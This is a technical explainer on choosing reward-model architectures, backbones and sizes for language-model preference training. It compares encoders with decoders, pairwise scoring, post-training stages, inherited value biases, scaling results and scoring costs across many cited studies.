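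Batch size can affect measured accuracy because it changes how much padding a text gets. This can slightly change the rounding in 16-bit arithmetic and reverse the ranking of a pair with nearly equal scores. Software faults can have larger effects. In one test, a DeBERTa model scored five copies of the same text in one batch, and the scores ranged from −1.98 to −2.74 when they should have been identical. In another model, truncation cut off the end marker where the program was supposed to read the score.

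Interconnects estimates that most results of this kind have an unavoidable error of 1% to 3%, as large as many of the gaps between leading models. A team can remove much of the problem from its own comparisons by running every model with its correct template and the same batch size, number format and length limit. Scoring five copies of one answer takes a minute and would have caught the DeBERTa fault.

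## Choosing the architecture and the pretrained model

A reward model can be built from an encoder family such as DeBERTa or a decoder family such as Llama, Qwen or Gemma. These families are often available at several stages of post-training. The evidence comparing families is much better than the evidence comparing encoders with decoders, because hardly anyone has trained an encoder and a decoder of the same size on the same preference pairs.

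### What the score can depend on

In both architectures, the score can depend on every word of the prompt and the answer, but the architectures differ in which words can affect each word's vector. Suppose an answer opens with "Fusion splits atoms" and ends with "Sorry, I mixed that up, fusion joins them." In a decoder, the vectors for the opening words don't depend on what follows, so only the vectors of later tokens can reflect the correction. An encoder can use the correction to update the opening words' vectors at each layer. A decoder can still score the answer properly, but the last token's vector has to contain everything the scoring head needs. *Probing Preference Representations* (2025) calls this last vector the "preference representation".

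*BiArbiter* tests the decoder's mask, which stops tokens from attending to later ones, by running the same four-billion-parameter backbone with and without the mask on its eight full-attention layers. The other 24 layers use a form of attention that needs less compute, and they stayed the same. Before any fine-tuning, removing the mask raised the RewardBench score from 84.65 to 86.28 and the RewardBench 2 score from 66.66 to 72.55. After 255 identical training steps, the unmasked version still scored higher on RewardBench, 87.67 to 86.63.

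An ordinary reward model would probably gain less from removing the causal mask. BiArbiter's input puts the judging criterion after the answer, so with the mask on, the answer's vectors can't reflect the criterion. The usual layout puts the prompt first, so every token of the answer can attend to it even with the mask on.

### Pretraining, context length and cost

Developers pretrain most encoders by hiding some tokens and having the model predict them from the words on both sides. They pretrain decoders by having the model predict each token from the ones before it. ELECTRA and DeBERTaV3 use a variant of the encoder method, in which a small helper network replaces some tokens with plausible alternatives and the main model identifies the replacements.

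The amount of training may matter more than the objective. Llama 3.1 8B was pretrained on about 15 trillion tokens, and its instruction-tuned version was then post-trained on conversations. Most encoders are smaller, were pretrained on less text and had no conversational post-training.

Context length alone can determine which model to use. DeBERTa was pretrained on texts of up to 512 tokens, or roughly 400 English words. It can process longer texts, but less reliably, so the prompt and answer together should ideally fit within that length. ModernBERT, a newer encoder, handles about 8,000 tokens, and Llama 3.1 handles about 128,000.

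Encoders need less computation than decoders mainly because they are smaller. One pass takes roughly two arithmetic operations per parameter per token, so a 400-million-parameter encoder needs about a twentieth of the computation of an eight-billion-parameter decoder on the same text. The gap narrows when many answers share a long prompt. In a decoder, the prompt's vectors don't depend on the answer, so the program can compute them once and reuse them, whereas an encoder has to process the prompt again for each answer. With a 1,500-token prompt and 16 answers of 300 tokens, the encoder processes 28,800 tokens and the decoder only 6,300, which reduces the encoder's advantage from a factor of 20 to about four.

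### Comparisons of encoders and decoders

OpenAssistant published one of the earliest open comparisons of backbones for reward models in 2023. The accuracies below are on validation pairs from the two human-labelled datasets it used:

| Backbone | WebGPT | Summaries |
|---|---|---|
| ELECTRA-large | 59.3% | 68.7% |
| DeBERTa-v3-large | 61.1% | 72.2% |
| DeBERTa-v3-base | 59.1% | 66.8% |

The two large models have 24 layers each and similar numbers of parameters outside their word embeddings, so the table is decent evidence that DeBERTa was the better backbone of the two for judging summaries. The gap on WebGPT is under two points, which could be the luck of a single training run. All three models are encoders, so the table can't show whether a decoder would have done better. It also says little about today's choices, since all three backbones predate ChatGPT. (The synthetic third dataset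 is no help either, because of its surface cues.)

Oprea and Bâra (2026), in *Preference learning in shades of gray*, compared ten models on Anthropic's helpful-harmless data, this time with both architectures:

| Model | Type | Parameters | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAssistant's later DeBERTa-v3-large reward model | Encoder | 435 million | 72% |
| Starling-RM | Decoder | 7 billion | 70% |
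| OpenAssistant's Pythia reward model | Decoder | 6.9 billion | 69% |
| DeBERTa-v3-base, further trained on language inference | Encoder | 86 million | 68% |
| E5-large | Encoder | 335 million | 67% |
| DeBERTa-v3-base | Encoder | 86 million | 66% |
| GPT-2 large, helpfulness reward model | Decoder | 774 million | 64% |
| BGE-large | Encoder | 335 million | 63% |
| GPT-2 large, harmlessness reward model | Decoder | 774 million | 62% |
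| Pythia 70M | Decoder | 70 million | 60% |

An encoder beat a decoder 16 times its size by two points, more than sampling error would explain with about 8,550 test pairs. But the models differ in size, age and earlier training as well as in architecture. Five of them were already reward models, perhaps trained partly on these same comparisons, while E5 and BGE were built for search. The two DeBERTa-v3-base models may be the most informative to compare, because they share a backbone. The version with extra training on language inference (judging whether one statement follows from another) scored two points higher.

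Oprea and Bâra also gave each model four extra inputs: the answer's length, its toxicity score, whether it is a refusal, and its similarity to the prompt. Accuracy rose for all ten models, and from 72% to 83% for the best one. The 83% is hard to reconcile with the noise in the labels, which by a rough estimate limits even a perfect model to about 75% on Anthropic's data. A team should reproduce such a large gain from four simple features before relying on it.

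Comparing encoders and decoders fairly requires models that are otherwise alike. In *Seq vs Seq*, Weller, Ricci and colleagues (2025) trained such pairs in at least five sizes, from 17 million to one billion parameters. The two models in each pair had the same data, layers and training recipe, and differed only in attention pattern and pretraining objective. The encoders did better at classification and retrieval, and the decoders at generating text. On MNLI, a standard test of language inference, an encoder with 400 million parameters beat a decoder with one billion, even after the decoder had been trained on 50 billion more tokens with the encoder's objective.

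They didn't test reward modelling. Scoring an answer resembles classification, so an encoder would probably score answers better than a decoder of the same size, but a team rarely chooses between models of equal size. The alternative to a 400-million-parameter encoder is often a post-trained decoder with several billion parameters.

### A fill-in-the-blank reward model

Pan (2025), in *Tiny Reward Models*, tested three ways of turning ModernBERT, a small modern encoder, into a reward model, using the versions with 150 and 400 million parameters. The first was an ordinary classification head on the start token's vector or the mean of all the vectors. This did poorly, although it is the standard method for encoders. Labelling each token of an answer as chosen or rejected also did poorly. A fill-in-the-blank format worked best. The input contains an instruction, the two answers labelled 0 and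 1, and the sentence "The better option is choice [MASK]", and the model predicts the hidden token.

A likely reason is that filling in blanks is what the encoder learned in pretraining. To predict a token, the model multiplies the vector h at the blank by a learned weight vector for each word in its vocabulary. If w₀ and w₁ are the weight vectors for "0" and "1", the log-odds of "0" over "1" are

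(w₀ − w₁) · h,

ignoring any constant. This has the same form as the linear scoring head, except that its weights come from pretraining instead of starting at random.

The format can also be used to judge one answer at a time. *BiArbiter* does this with the same calculation, using one option for "satisfies" the criterion and another for "does not satisfy". A team whose encoder trains badly with a new head could try this before giving up on scoring answers separately.

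Pan trained one specialist model each for chat, reasoning and safety, and also a single model on all the data. The overall scores are averages over the three categories, with RewardBench's chat and hard chat merged into one:

| Model | Parameters | Chat | Reasoning | Safety | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three large specialists | 400 million each | 78.8 | 91.2 | 89.3 | 86.4 |
| One large combined model | 400 million | 71.0 | 76.7 | 79.2 | 75.6 |
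| Three base specialists | 150 million each | 73.5 | 83.3 | 78.4 | 78.4 |
| Llama3-SteerLM-RM | 70 billion | 89.7 | 90.6 | 92.8 | 91.0 |
| OpenAssistant's later DeBERTa-v3-large | 400 million | 82.8 | 38.5 | 73.4 | 64.9 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet as a judge | Not public | 93.0 | 84.7 | 81.6 | 86.4 |

The reasoning specialist matched a reward model 175 times its size. Pan trained it with DoRA, a variant of LoRA that adjusts the magnitude and direction of the weights separately. DoRA did much better than full fine-tuning. Pan also froze the lower layers to preserve what the encoder had already learned about language.

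These results are promising, but the comparison favours the small models. They saw both answers at once, whereas the official RewardBench procedure has classifiers score each answer separately. Pan acknowledges this. The difference may matter most in reasoning, where a model that sees both maths solutions can compare the answer formats that give away which one is correct.

The score of 86.4 also comes from three models, each tested only on its own category. A live service would have to sort requests by category first, and some requests belong to more than one. The combined model is closer to what a general assistant needs, but it scored nearly 11 points lower. Even the specialists with 150 million parameters beat it. Averaging the specialists' weights into one model didn't work either.

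Chat was the weakest category for the large specialists. Pan suspects this is because decoders have usually had conversational post-training and ModernBERT hasn't. One epoch of fine-tuning on conversations before the preference training raised the chat score from 78.8 to 83.9, which supports that explanation.

### Reading both answers at once

Pan's format uses joint encoding, in which the model takes the prompt and both answers as one input and predicts which answer is better. The best-known small model of this kind is PairRM, which has about 400 million parameters and a DeBERTa backbone. It comes from *LLM-Blender* (2023), which combines the outputs of several language models. The ranker compares candidate answers in pairs and filters out the weak ones, and a second model merges the best into a single answer.

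Joint encoding makes small differences between answers easier to find. Two solutions to a maths problem may be identical except for one minus sign. A model that scores them separately has to detect the error without comparing the solutions, then turn it into a difference between two nearly equal scores. A joint model can attend from the sign in one solution to the sign in the other.

The drawback is that the prediction can depend on the order of the answers. Let g(A, B) be the model's log-odds that A is better when A comes first. A consistent model would have g(B, A) = −g(A, B), but nothing in the network guarantees it. Suppose g(A, B) = 1.2 and g(B, A) = 0.4. The model then prefers whichever answer comes first. A common remedy is to run both orders and combine them:

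½ (g(A, B) − g(B, A)) = ½ (1.2 − 0.4) = 0.4.

The result favours A with a probability of 60%, and swapping the answers only flips its sign. Shuffling the order of the answers during training reduces the problem but doesn't remove it.

Joint predictions can also be circular, ranking A above B, B above C, and C above A, which can't happen with separate scores. Human preferences are sometimes circular too, so a cycle isn't always an error, but best-of-N selection needs one winner. A team can choose it by adding up each answer's log-odds against all the others and taking the highest total, though the winner may then change when an unrelated answer is added or removed.

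Cost is the most serious problem in selection. Here are the requirements for 16 answers of 300 tokens each to a 200-token prompt:

| Method | Passes | Tokens processed |
|---|---|---|
| Separate scores | 16 | 8,000 |
| Every pair, one order | 120 | 96,000 |
| Every pair, both orders | 240 | 192,000 |
| Knockout tournament, one order | 15 | 12,000 |

A knockout tournament keeps the number of comparisons manageable, but it finds only a winner, and one mistaken comparison can eliminate the best answer. Joint encoding is also awkward for reinforcement learning, which needs a score for each answer. Joint encoding makes most sense with only two or three candidates, or as a second step after a separate scorer has produced a shortlist. Pan's experiments don't show how much accuracy it adds, because they didn't test the same fill-in-the-blank model on one answer at a time.

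### Differences between pretrained families

In December 2024, about half of the top 30 entries on RewardBench were built on Llama 3 models. Ahrabian, Jandaghi and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling*, tested whether Llama 3 was a good default. They used about 4,500 GPU-hours to build reward models on 40 chat models with 0.5 to 10 billion parameters.

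The researchers trained each backbone both with the Bradley-Terry loss on HelpSteer2-Preference and with regression on the original HelpSteer2, in which annotators had rated each answer on attributes such as correctness and verbosity. They tuned the learning rate separately for every backbone. For the regression models, they also searched for the weights that best combined the attributes into one score.

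Replacing the Llama model with the best alternative in the same size group gained between 3 and 14 points on RewardBench:

| Training and size group | Llama default | Best alternative | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regression, under 3 billion | Llama 3.2 1B: 67.8 | Qwen 2.5 1.5B: 78.6 | 10.8 |
| Regression, 3 to 6 billion | Llama 3.2 3B: 77.7 | Qwen 2.5 3B: 80.8 | 3.1 |
| Regression, over 6 billion | Llama 3.1 8B: 83.2 | Gemma 2 9B: 88.1 | 4.9 |
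| Bradley-Terry, under 3 billion | Llama 3.2 1B: 55.6 | Gemma 2 2B: 69.9 | 14.3 |
| Bradley-Terry, 3 to 6 billion | Llama 3.2 3B: 56.9 | Qwen 2.5 3B: 70.5 | 13.6 |
| Bradley-Terry, over 6 billion | Llama 3.1 8B: 68.7 | Qwen 2.5 7B: 76.1 | 7.4 |

The gains are real but somewhat inflated, partly because a backbone picked as the best of many after seeing the results may owe some of its score to luck. The backbones within a group also differ in size, and Gemma 2 2B has about twice as many parameters as Llama 3.2 1B.

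The best backbone also depended on the training method. Phi-3-small ranked second among all 40 models when trained with the Bradley-Terry loss, but second to last among models with over six billion parameters when trained with regression. Ahrabian and colleagues report that Bradley-Terry training was less stable than regression and overfitted more, and its scores were much lower for nearly every backbone. With fewer than 7,000 training pairs, some of those scores may be due more to an unlucky run than to the backbone.

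All 40 models date from 2023 and 2024, so which ones scored best matters less now than how large the gaps between them were. A team could easily gain more from trying three or four current backbones on its own preference pairs than from adjusting the loss.

Public benchmark scores can help draw up the shortlist. Several had correlations of 0.8 or more with reward-model performance across the 40 backbones, and ANLI, a deliberately difficult test of language inference, had the highest. But a benchmark can correlate well across all 40 and still fail to identify the best few. A formula combining two coding tests, a toxicity test, an instruction-following test and the number of parameters matched the top five to ten better, by 18% on average. The final formula was fitted to the same 40 models, so it may do less well on new ones.

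### Strengths in particular subjects

Malik and colleagues used far more data in their experiments for RewardBench 2, about 350,000 pairs when they combined the Tulu and Skywork sets. They found that the ranking of two popular backbones depended on the training data:

| Training pairs | Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct | Llama 3.1 8B Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Tulu | 63.7 | 69.4 |
| Skywork | 64.5 | 70.5 |
| Both | 73.3 | 72.8 |

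Each number is the best result over several training settings. Llama led by about six points when the models were trained on either dataset alone, but Qwen led by half a point when they were trained on both. Most of that reversal came from the small ties subset, where Qwen's score jumped to 87.6. Without that subset, Llama would average 72.1 and Qwen 70.4 after training on both datasets.

The differences by subject are more useful than the averages. With both datasets, the Qwen model scored 71.6 on maths, ahead of the Llama model at 61.7 and a reward model built on Llama 3.1 70B at 69.9. Qwen's language models were already strong at maths, and that ability seems to have carried over from the backbone. The Llama model was about ten points ahead on safety (89.6 to 79.8) and nine on staying on topic (90.7 to 81.4). A team could reasonably choose Qwen for a maths tutor's reward model and Llama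 for a general assistant's.

### Which stage of post-training to start from

Developers often release several versions of a model. For Tulu 3 8B, the Allen Institute for AI took the pretrained Llama 3.1 8B and applied supervised fine-tuning (SFT), then direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on preference pairs without a separate reward model, and finally reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. It released the model from the end of each stage. Both of the studies above used these versions as backbones:

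| Backbone | Ahrabian and colleagues, regression, RewardBench | Malik and colleagues, Bradley-Terry, RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, pretrained only | 72.9 | 64.9 |
| Tulu 3 after SFT | 84.2 | 68.2 |
| Tulu 3 after DPO | 81.6 | 68.7 |
| Tulu 3 after reinforcement learning | 80.2 | 68.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 83.2 | 72.8 |

The columns use different benchmarks, so only the differences within each column are comparable. Both studies found that a post-trained backbone beat one that was only pretrained. Malik and colleagues saw the same with Qwen 2.5 7B, whose score rose from 68.2 to 73.3.

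The two groups found different effects from the training stages after SFT. Ahrabian and colleagues found that DPO and reinforcement learning made the backbone worse, mainly in reasoning, where the score fell from 85.8 to 80.1 after DPO and to 78.5 after reinforcement learning. They suggest that these stages concentrate on human preferences and somewhat weaken other abilities. The drop in reasoning is odd because the last stage trains mathematical skill, although most of RewardBench's reasoning pairs are about code. Malik and colleagues found that the later stages made almost no difference.

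The disagreement is smaller than it looks in the table. When Malik and colleagues trained on only one dataset, the later versions of Tulu 3 also did worse than the SFT version, by 0.7 to 1.5 points. The SFT version had an advantage because they did most of their early tuning on it, and differences this small are close to those between two identical runs. The larger drop in the other study came from a much smaller training set. More preference data may make up for whatever the model lost in the later stages.

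The averages also combine gains in some categories with losses in others. In the runs with both datasets, switching from the SFT model to the final Tulu 3 model raised factuality from 73.3 to 76.4 and maths from 57.9 to 61.7, but lowered safety from 89.8 to 86.4 and staying on topic from 88.9 to 84.8.

The two studies also disagree about Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. It scored a point below the Tulu SFT model in Ahrabian and colleagues' regression runs, but well above it in Malik and colleagues' Bradley-Terry runs. The training method may explain the difference, because Llama also scored higher, by 68.7 to 62.1, when Ahrabian and colleagues trained with Bradley-Terry.

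A post-trained model is therefore the safer starting point, and there is no strong reason to prefer SFT to the later stages. For reinforcement learning, this choice probably matters less than whether the reward model shares an origin with the assistant, since Malik and colleagues' reward models barely improved the assistant when their origins differed.

### Values inherited from pretraining

Two reward models can be equally accurate on held-out pairs and still score answers differently on matters those pairs don't cover. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, looked for such differences with prompts like "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Because the answer is a single word, they could score every token in a model's vocabulary as a possible answer. Earlier work had used this method on two reward models that the same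 developer had trained on the same preference data. The Gemma-based model gave its highest scores to variations of "Love", and the Llama-based one to variations of "Freedom".

To measure the pattern, they tested ten leading reward models on 54 versions of the prompt, half about the best thing and half about the worst. They used 263 words that psychologists had classified as relating to agency (such as "success" and "skills") or communion (such as "love" and "friends"). For the best thing, the Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than the Gemma-based models did, and communion words lower. For the worst thing, the pattern reversed. The effects were medium-sized. Even the Llama-based models' ten highest-scoring tokens included more communion words than agency words (3.67 versus 2.33 on average), while the Gemma-based models' top ten averaged five communion words and no agency words.

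The researchers found the same split in the language models themselves, including the versions with pretraining alone. One of their methods treats the difference between two language models as a reward. If penalised reinforcement learning turned the first model into the second, the reward for an answer must have been proportional to log(q/p), plus a constant for the prompt, where p and q are the probabilities that the first and second models give to that answer. This ratio can be huge for tokens that neither model would ever write, so they weighted it by the average probability:

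score = ½ (p + q)(log q − log p).

A token whose probability rises from 2% to 30% scores 0.16 × 2.71 = 0.43. One that rises from one in a trillion to one in a hundred million has a larger log ratio, 9.2, but its score is practically zero. In the comparison from Gemma 2 2B to Llama 3.2 3B, "Freedom" had the highest score of about 85,500 tokens, and "Love" had the second lowest, just above a formatting mark. "Freedom" scored higher than "Love" in all 21 pairings of Gemma 2 and Llama 3 models tested, and the gap generally grew with model size.

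Public reward models differ in many ways besides their backbones, so Christian and colleagues also trained their own from Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B, using identical settings and data. With 77,000 Skywork pairs, the gap between the two models was widest at the start, narrowed over the first third of training, and then stopped closing. In runs with 13,000 to 106,000 pairs from another source, more data reduced the gap. It took roughly 100,000 pairs to bring the Llama and Gemma models close together, and a gap between Qwen and the other two still remained. Two public models trained on over 630,000 pairs also differed strikingly, possibly because their training method was designed to preserve the backbone's ability to generate text.

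Many preference datasets, including WebGPT's and HelpSteer2-Preference, are far smaller than that. The Bradley-Terry loss corrects the backbone's biases only where the training pairs are relevant to them, and a dataset full of coding questions may contain few pairs that relate to love or freedom.

It's less clear how much this matters for full-length answers. The main tests used one-word answers, and the controlled runs used only small backbones. Earlier experiments with longer outputs found similar patterns, but a general leaning towards "Freedom" might rarely change which of two essays scores higher. A team can check this by training reward models from two backbone families, scoring answers to the value-laden questions its users ask, and having people judge the pairs on which the two models disagree.

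## Choosing the model size

Most pretrained model families come in several sizes. A larger backbone usually ranks answers more accurately but takes more compute to score each one. A team therefore needs to know how much accuracy each increase in size adds. Many published comparisons can't show this because the larger model also differs in other ways.

A fair comparison of model sizes uses backbones from the same family and stage of post-training, with the same training pairs and the same held-out test pairs. It also requires tuning each size separately with equal effort, because large models tend to need lower learning rates, and a rate chosen on a small model can make a large one look worse than it is.

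Model sizes within a family grow by multiplication, so it is natural to measure the gain in score per doubling of parameters. If a model with N₁ parameters scores a₁ and one with N₂ parameters scores a₂, this gain is (a₂ − a₁) / log₂(N₂/N₁).

### An early estimate from summaries

In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) trained seven reward models with 160 million to 13 billion parameters on 8,000 to 64,000 of OpenAI's summary comparisons. All had GPT-3-style decoder backbones. Doubling the training data raised validation accuracy by about 1.1 points, and doubling the model's size raised it by about 1.8. At those rates, doubling the size raised accuracy about as much as tripling the number of comparisons.

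Accuracy rose at a similar rate on news articles, which the models hadn't seen in preference training. A model with 1.3 billion parameters agreed with annotators on 62.4% of pairs and one with 6.7 billion on 66.5%, a gain of 1.7 points per doubling. The larger model also made mistakes less than half as often when the researchers swapped the roles of the people in a summary (2.8% against 7.1%). It was still biased towards longer summaries. When annotators improved a summary by shortening it, the larger model preferred the improved version only 62.6% of the time, compared with 76.4% for people.

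Label noise makes these gains look smaller than they are. If about 83% of the labels are right, as the agreement rate for this dataset implies, a measured gain of 1.8 points corresponds to a true gain of about 2.7. But the backbones are from 2020, and the gains may be different for current ones.

### The Skywork-Reward-V2 ladder

The best recent evidence comes from Skywork-Reward-V2. Liu and colleagues trained four sizes of Qwen3 on the same 26 million curated pairs and tested them on seven benchmarks:

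| Parameters | Average of seven benchmarks | Gain per doubling from the previous size | JudgeBench | RM-Bench, easy | RM-Bench, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 70.9 | – | 67.6 | 90.3 | 54.8 |
| 1.7 billion | 75.2 | 2.9 | 72.9 | 93.0 | 59.7 |
| 4 billion | 77.8 | 2.1 | 69.5 | 92.1 | 67.9 |
| 8 billion | 79.3 | 1.5 | 73.4 | 91.9 | 70.1 |

Doubling the number of parameters adds 2.2 points on average, but each doubling adds less than the one before. Some of the slowdown may come from tests that leave little room for higher scores. On the original RewardBench, for example, the score rose by only 0.3 points between four and eight billion parameters.

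The benefit of a larger model also depends on the task. Size made almost no difference on RM-Bench's easy pairs, where the better answer also has the more attractive style, but it added 15 points on the hard ones. On RewardBench 2, going from 0.6 to 8 billion parameters raised the factuality score from 58.2 to 79.8, but the maths score only from 71.6 to 77.0. Factuality may have improved more because a larger network can store more facts.

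JudgeBench, a test of difficult pairs with checkable answers, is an exception to the pattern of larger models scoring higher. The model with 1.7 billion parameters beats the one with four billion by 3.4 points, but this could easily be chance. The larger model got only nine fewer of the 350 pairs in this version right (five in reasoning, two in maths and two in coding). The average gives all four subjects equal weight, so the 42 coding pairs count for a quarter of the score.

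Liu and colleagues also trained three Llama models on the same data, which averaged 72.3 with one billion parameters, 77.1 with three billion and 85.8 with eight billion. For these models, the gain per doubling in size grew from 3.0 to 6.1 points. The two smaller models are from the Llama 3.2 release and the largest is from Llama 3.1, so part of the last gain may come from differences in pretraining. At eight billion parameters, the Llama and Qwen3 models differed by 6.5 points, which is more than Qwen3 gained between 1.7 and 8 billion.

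### A small new model and a large old one

The Qwen3 model with 1.7 billion parameters also beat INF-ORM, a 70-billion-parameter classifier from 2024, by 75.2 to 73.8. It scored higher on five of the seven benchmarks and lower on the two versions of RewardBench.

Size may still matter. INF-ORM's developers trained it on a version of Skywork's earlier dataset of about 80,000 pairs, roughly a three-hundredth as many as the newer model had, and used a different backbone and loss. To separate the effect of size from that of data, someone would have to train a 70-billion-parameter model on the 26 million pairs. Liu and colleagues expected a 70-billion-parameter backbone to do better, but they stopped at eight billion because of the cost of training and running anything larger.

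The comparison is still useful to a team choosing between the two finished models, because the smaller one needs about a fortieth of the computation and is at least as good on most of these tests.

### Eight billion and 70 billion parameters

Malik and colleagues trained matched pairs of models on the combined Tulu and Skywork data and tested them on RewardBench 2:

| Subset | Llama 3.1 Instruct, 8B → 70B | Tulu 3 SFT, 8B → 70B |
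|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 74.3 → 81.3 | 73.3 → 80.8 |
| Precise instructions | 44.4 → 41.9 | 38.8 → 36.9 |
| Math | 61.7 → 69.9 | 57.9 → 67.8 |
| Safety | 89.6 → 88.4 | 89.8 → 86.9 |
| Focus | 90.7 → 86.5 | 88.9 → 77.8 |
| Ties | 76.4 → 88.3 | 60.6 → 83.1 |
| Average | 72.8 → 76.1 | 68.2 → 72.2 |

The gains are 1.1 and 1.3 points per doubling of model size, and much of this improvement comes from the small ties subset. Without that subset, the larger Llama model leads by 1.5 points in total and the larger Tulu model by 0.3.

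The averages hide large changes in both directions. Factuality and maths improved by seven to ten points. The drop on precise instructions is only three or four prompts, but the Tulu model's drop on focus (staying on topic) is about 55 prompts, too many to be explained by sampling error. It's not clear that size caused that drop, because focus improved with size in the Qwen3 models.

Unequal tuning is one possible cause. Malik and colleagues did most of their tuning on eight-billion-parameter models and then tried only selected settings at 70 billion. The larger models might have done better if tuned as thoroughly, so these gains are probably underestimates.

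### WorldPM: 15 million votes from a forum

Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *WorldPM*, studied a wider range of sizes. They collected 15 million pairs of answers from the forum network StackExchange, each pair responding to the same question, and treated the answer with more net votes as preferred. They trained Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 7 and 72 billion parameters for one epoch, with the same learning rate and batch size throughout, and tracked the Bradley-Terry loss on 12 test sets.

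The results depended on the kind of test:

- On three adversarial sets, in which the worse answer contains a planted error or strays from the question, the loss fell steadily with more training at every size.
- On six objective sets with checkable answers, the smallest model didn't improve on any. The middle one improved slightly on two and got worse on some of the harder ones. The largest improved on all six.
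- On three subjective sets, labelled by Chatbot Arena users, trained annotators and GPT-4, more training didn't lower the loss at any size. The 7-billion and 72-billion models did about equally well.

Wang and colleagues think that style explains much of the subjective result. Early in training, the models relied heavily on length, ordering 82% of forum pairs correctly when the preferred answer was longer but only 57% when it was shorter. The 57% figure then rose while the 82% figure stayed about the same, and larger models depended less on length and formatting. If annotators still favour long, heavily formatted answers, a model that no longer favours them will match the annotators' labels less often.

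To test this, the researchers fitted the labels with

R = αD + β · Z,

where D is the difference between the model's scores and Z contains the differences in length and in the number of lists, headers and bold passages. The β terms absorb the annotators' taste for style, so what remains depends more on content. With this adjustment, the 72-billion model did better than the 7-billion one on the human-labelled sets, though still slightly worse on GPT-4's labels. More training still didn't help, and the researchers leave that question open. Their use of loss instead of accuracy may be part of the reason, since overconfidence raises the loss without changing the order.

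The same work contains a more ordinary comparison. As a baseline, Wang and colleagues fine-tuned the 7-billion and 72-billion models on three public preference datasets without the forum training. The table averages their style-adjusted accuracies over eight objective and three adversarial tests:

| Training data | Pairs | Objective tests, 7B → 72B | Adversarial tests, 7B → 72B | Chatbot Arena votes, 7B → 72B |
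|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2 | 7,000 | 67.3 → 69.7 | 79.5 → 83.0 | 63.3 → 64.8 |
| UltraFeedback | 100,000 | 68.1 → 72.2 | 79.8 → 84.0 | 63.2 → 65.1 |
| RLHFlow | 800,000 | 72.4 → 78.1 | 82.4 → 85.9 | 66.2 → 68.1 |

On the objective tests, the gain from using the larger model grew with the size of the dataset, from 2.4 points to 5.7. The datasets also differ in quality and subject, but the pattern makes sense, since a few thousand pairs may be too few to draw out the knowledge in a large backbone. More data could also make up for a smaller model. On both the objective tests and the human votes, the 7-billion-parameter model trained on 800,000 pairs beat the 72-billion-parameter model trained on 7,000. On a test of harmlessness, however, the larger model scored lower than the smaller one with all three datasets.

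### POLAR's power law

Dou, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models*, report a precise relationship between size and loss for a method they call POLAR. Its training signal isn't human preference. One language model writes two answers to a prompt, A₁ and A₂, and a different language model writes a third, B₁. The reward model reads A₁ as a reference, scores the other two against it, and learns to give A₂ the higher score:

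loss = −log σ(r(A₁, A₂) − r(A₁, B₁)).

If A is the weaker writer, the model should score the weaker answer higher. This task teaches the model to notice differences between writers, and the team can generate unlimited examples without annotators. The team then fine-tunes the model on human rankings, so that it measures quality by closeness to a good reference answer.

Dou and colleagues trained five models with 50 million to one billion parameters on the first task and fitted the validation loss as

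L = 0.9 · N^(−0.0425),

where N is the number of parameters. Doubling N multiplies the loss by 2^(−0.0425) = 0.971, a reduction of 2.9%. A tenfold increase reduces it by 9.3%, and halving it would take a model about 12 million times as large. The curve fits the five points closely (R² = 0.989), but it predicts how well a model can tell writers apart, and a team can't convert that into ranking accuracy on human preferences.

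After fine-tuning, the reward models with 1.8 and 7 billion parameters did about equally well on preference tests. But in reinforcement learning, the larger one produced better assistants from all four starting models. The difference was 3.6 points for Llama 3.1 8B (an average of 56.3 against 52.7 over 20 benchmarks), 1.9 for a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, and about 0.6 for the other two.

Dou and colleagues also trained ordinary reward models of both sizes on the human rankings, with no POLAR training and no reference answers. An assistant that started at 56.5 reached 57.6 with the smaller model and 59.7 with the larger. A team that plans to use reinforcement learning should therefore be careful about choosing the smaller of two reward models just because their ranking accuracies are close.

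### Cases in which the larger model did no better

Some researchers have concluded that size does little for classifiers. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *RM-R1*, point to two developers whose smaller reward models had higher averages than their larger ones, "showing no advantage of scaling":

| Model | RewardBench | RM-Bench | RMB | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternLM2, 7B | 87.6 | 67.1 | 67.1 | 73.9 |
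| InternLM2, 20B | 90.2 | 68.3 | 62.9 | 73.6 |
| Skywork, Llama 3.1 8B | 92.5 | 70.1 | 69.3 | 77.5 |
| Skywork, Gemma 2 27B | 93.8 | 67.3 | 60.2 | 73.8 |

The InternLM2 models differ by only 0.3 points on average, and the larger one is ahead on two of the three tests. The Skywork models belong to different families, so that comparison doesn't isolate the effect of size. The result also depends on the version. When Liu and colleagues tested later releases of the same two Skywork models on seven benchmarks, the 27-billion-parameter model led by 71.2 to 69.1.

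Chen and colleagues make the claim only about some classifiers. Their generative judges, built on Qwen2.5, improved from 73.9 with 7 billion parameters to 77.8 with 14 billion and 81.2 with 32 billion.

A noisy test can also hide a larger model's advantage. In *Towards Understanding the Influence of Reward Margin on Preference Model Performance*, Qin, Feng and Yang (2024) report that reward models built on Llama 7B and Llama 13B reached 71.68% and 72.04% accuracy, respectively, on Anthropic's helpful-harmless test set. The difference is about 31 pairs out of 8,552, well within sampling error. Label errors would also halve any true difference on this dataset, and both models were close to its estimated accuracy ceiling of about 75%. A much smaller model, Pythia 410M, reached only 58.92%, but it belongs to a different family.

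### The cost of scoring 16 answers

Suppose a service scores 16 answers separately, and each input contains the 200-token prompt and a 300-token answer, for a total of 8,000 tokens. At two operations per parameter per token, a model with 1.7 billion parameters needs 2 × 1.7 billion × 8,000, or about 27 trillion operations. The table assumes a GPU that sustains 200 trillion operations per second and rents for $2 an hour, but real speeds and prices vary a lot.

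| | 1.7 billion | 8 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Operations per request | 27 trillion | 128 trillion |
| GPU time per request | 0.14 seconds | 0.64 seconds |
| Cost of a million requests | $76 | $356 |
| Memory for the weights, at 16 bits | 3.4 GB | 16 GB |

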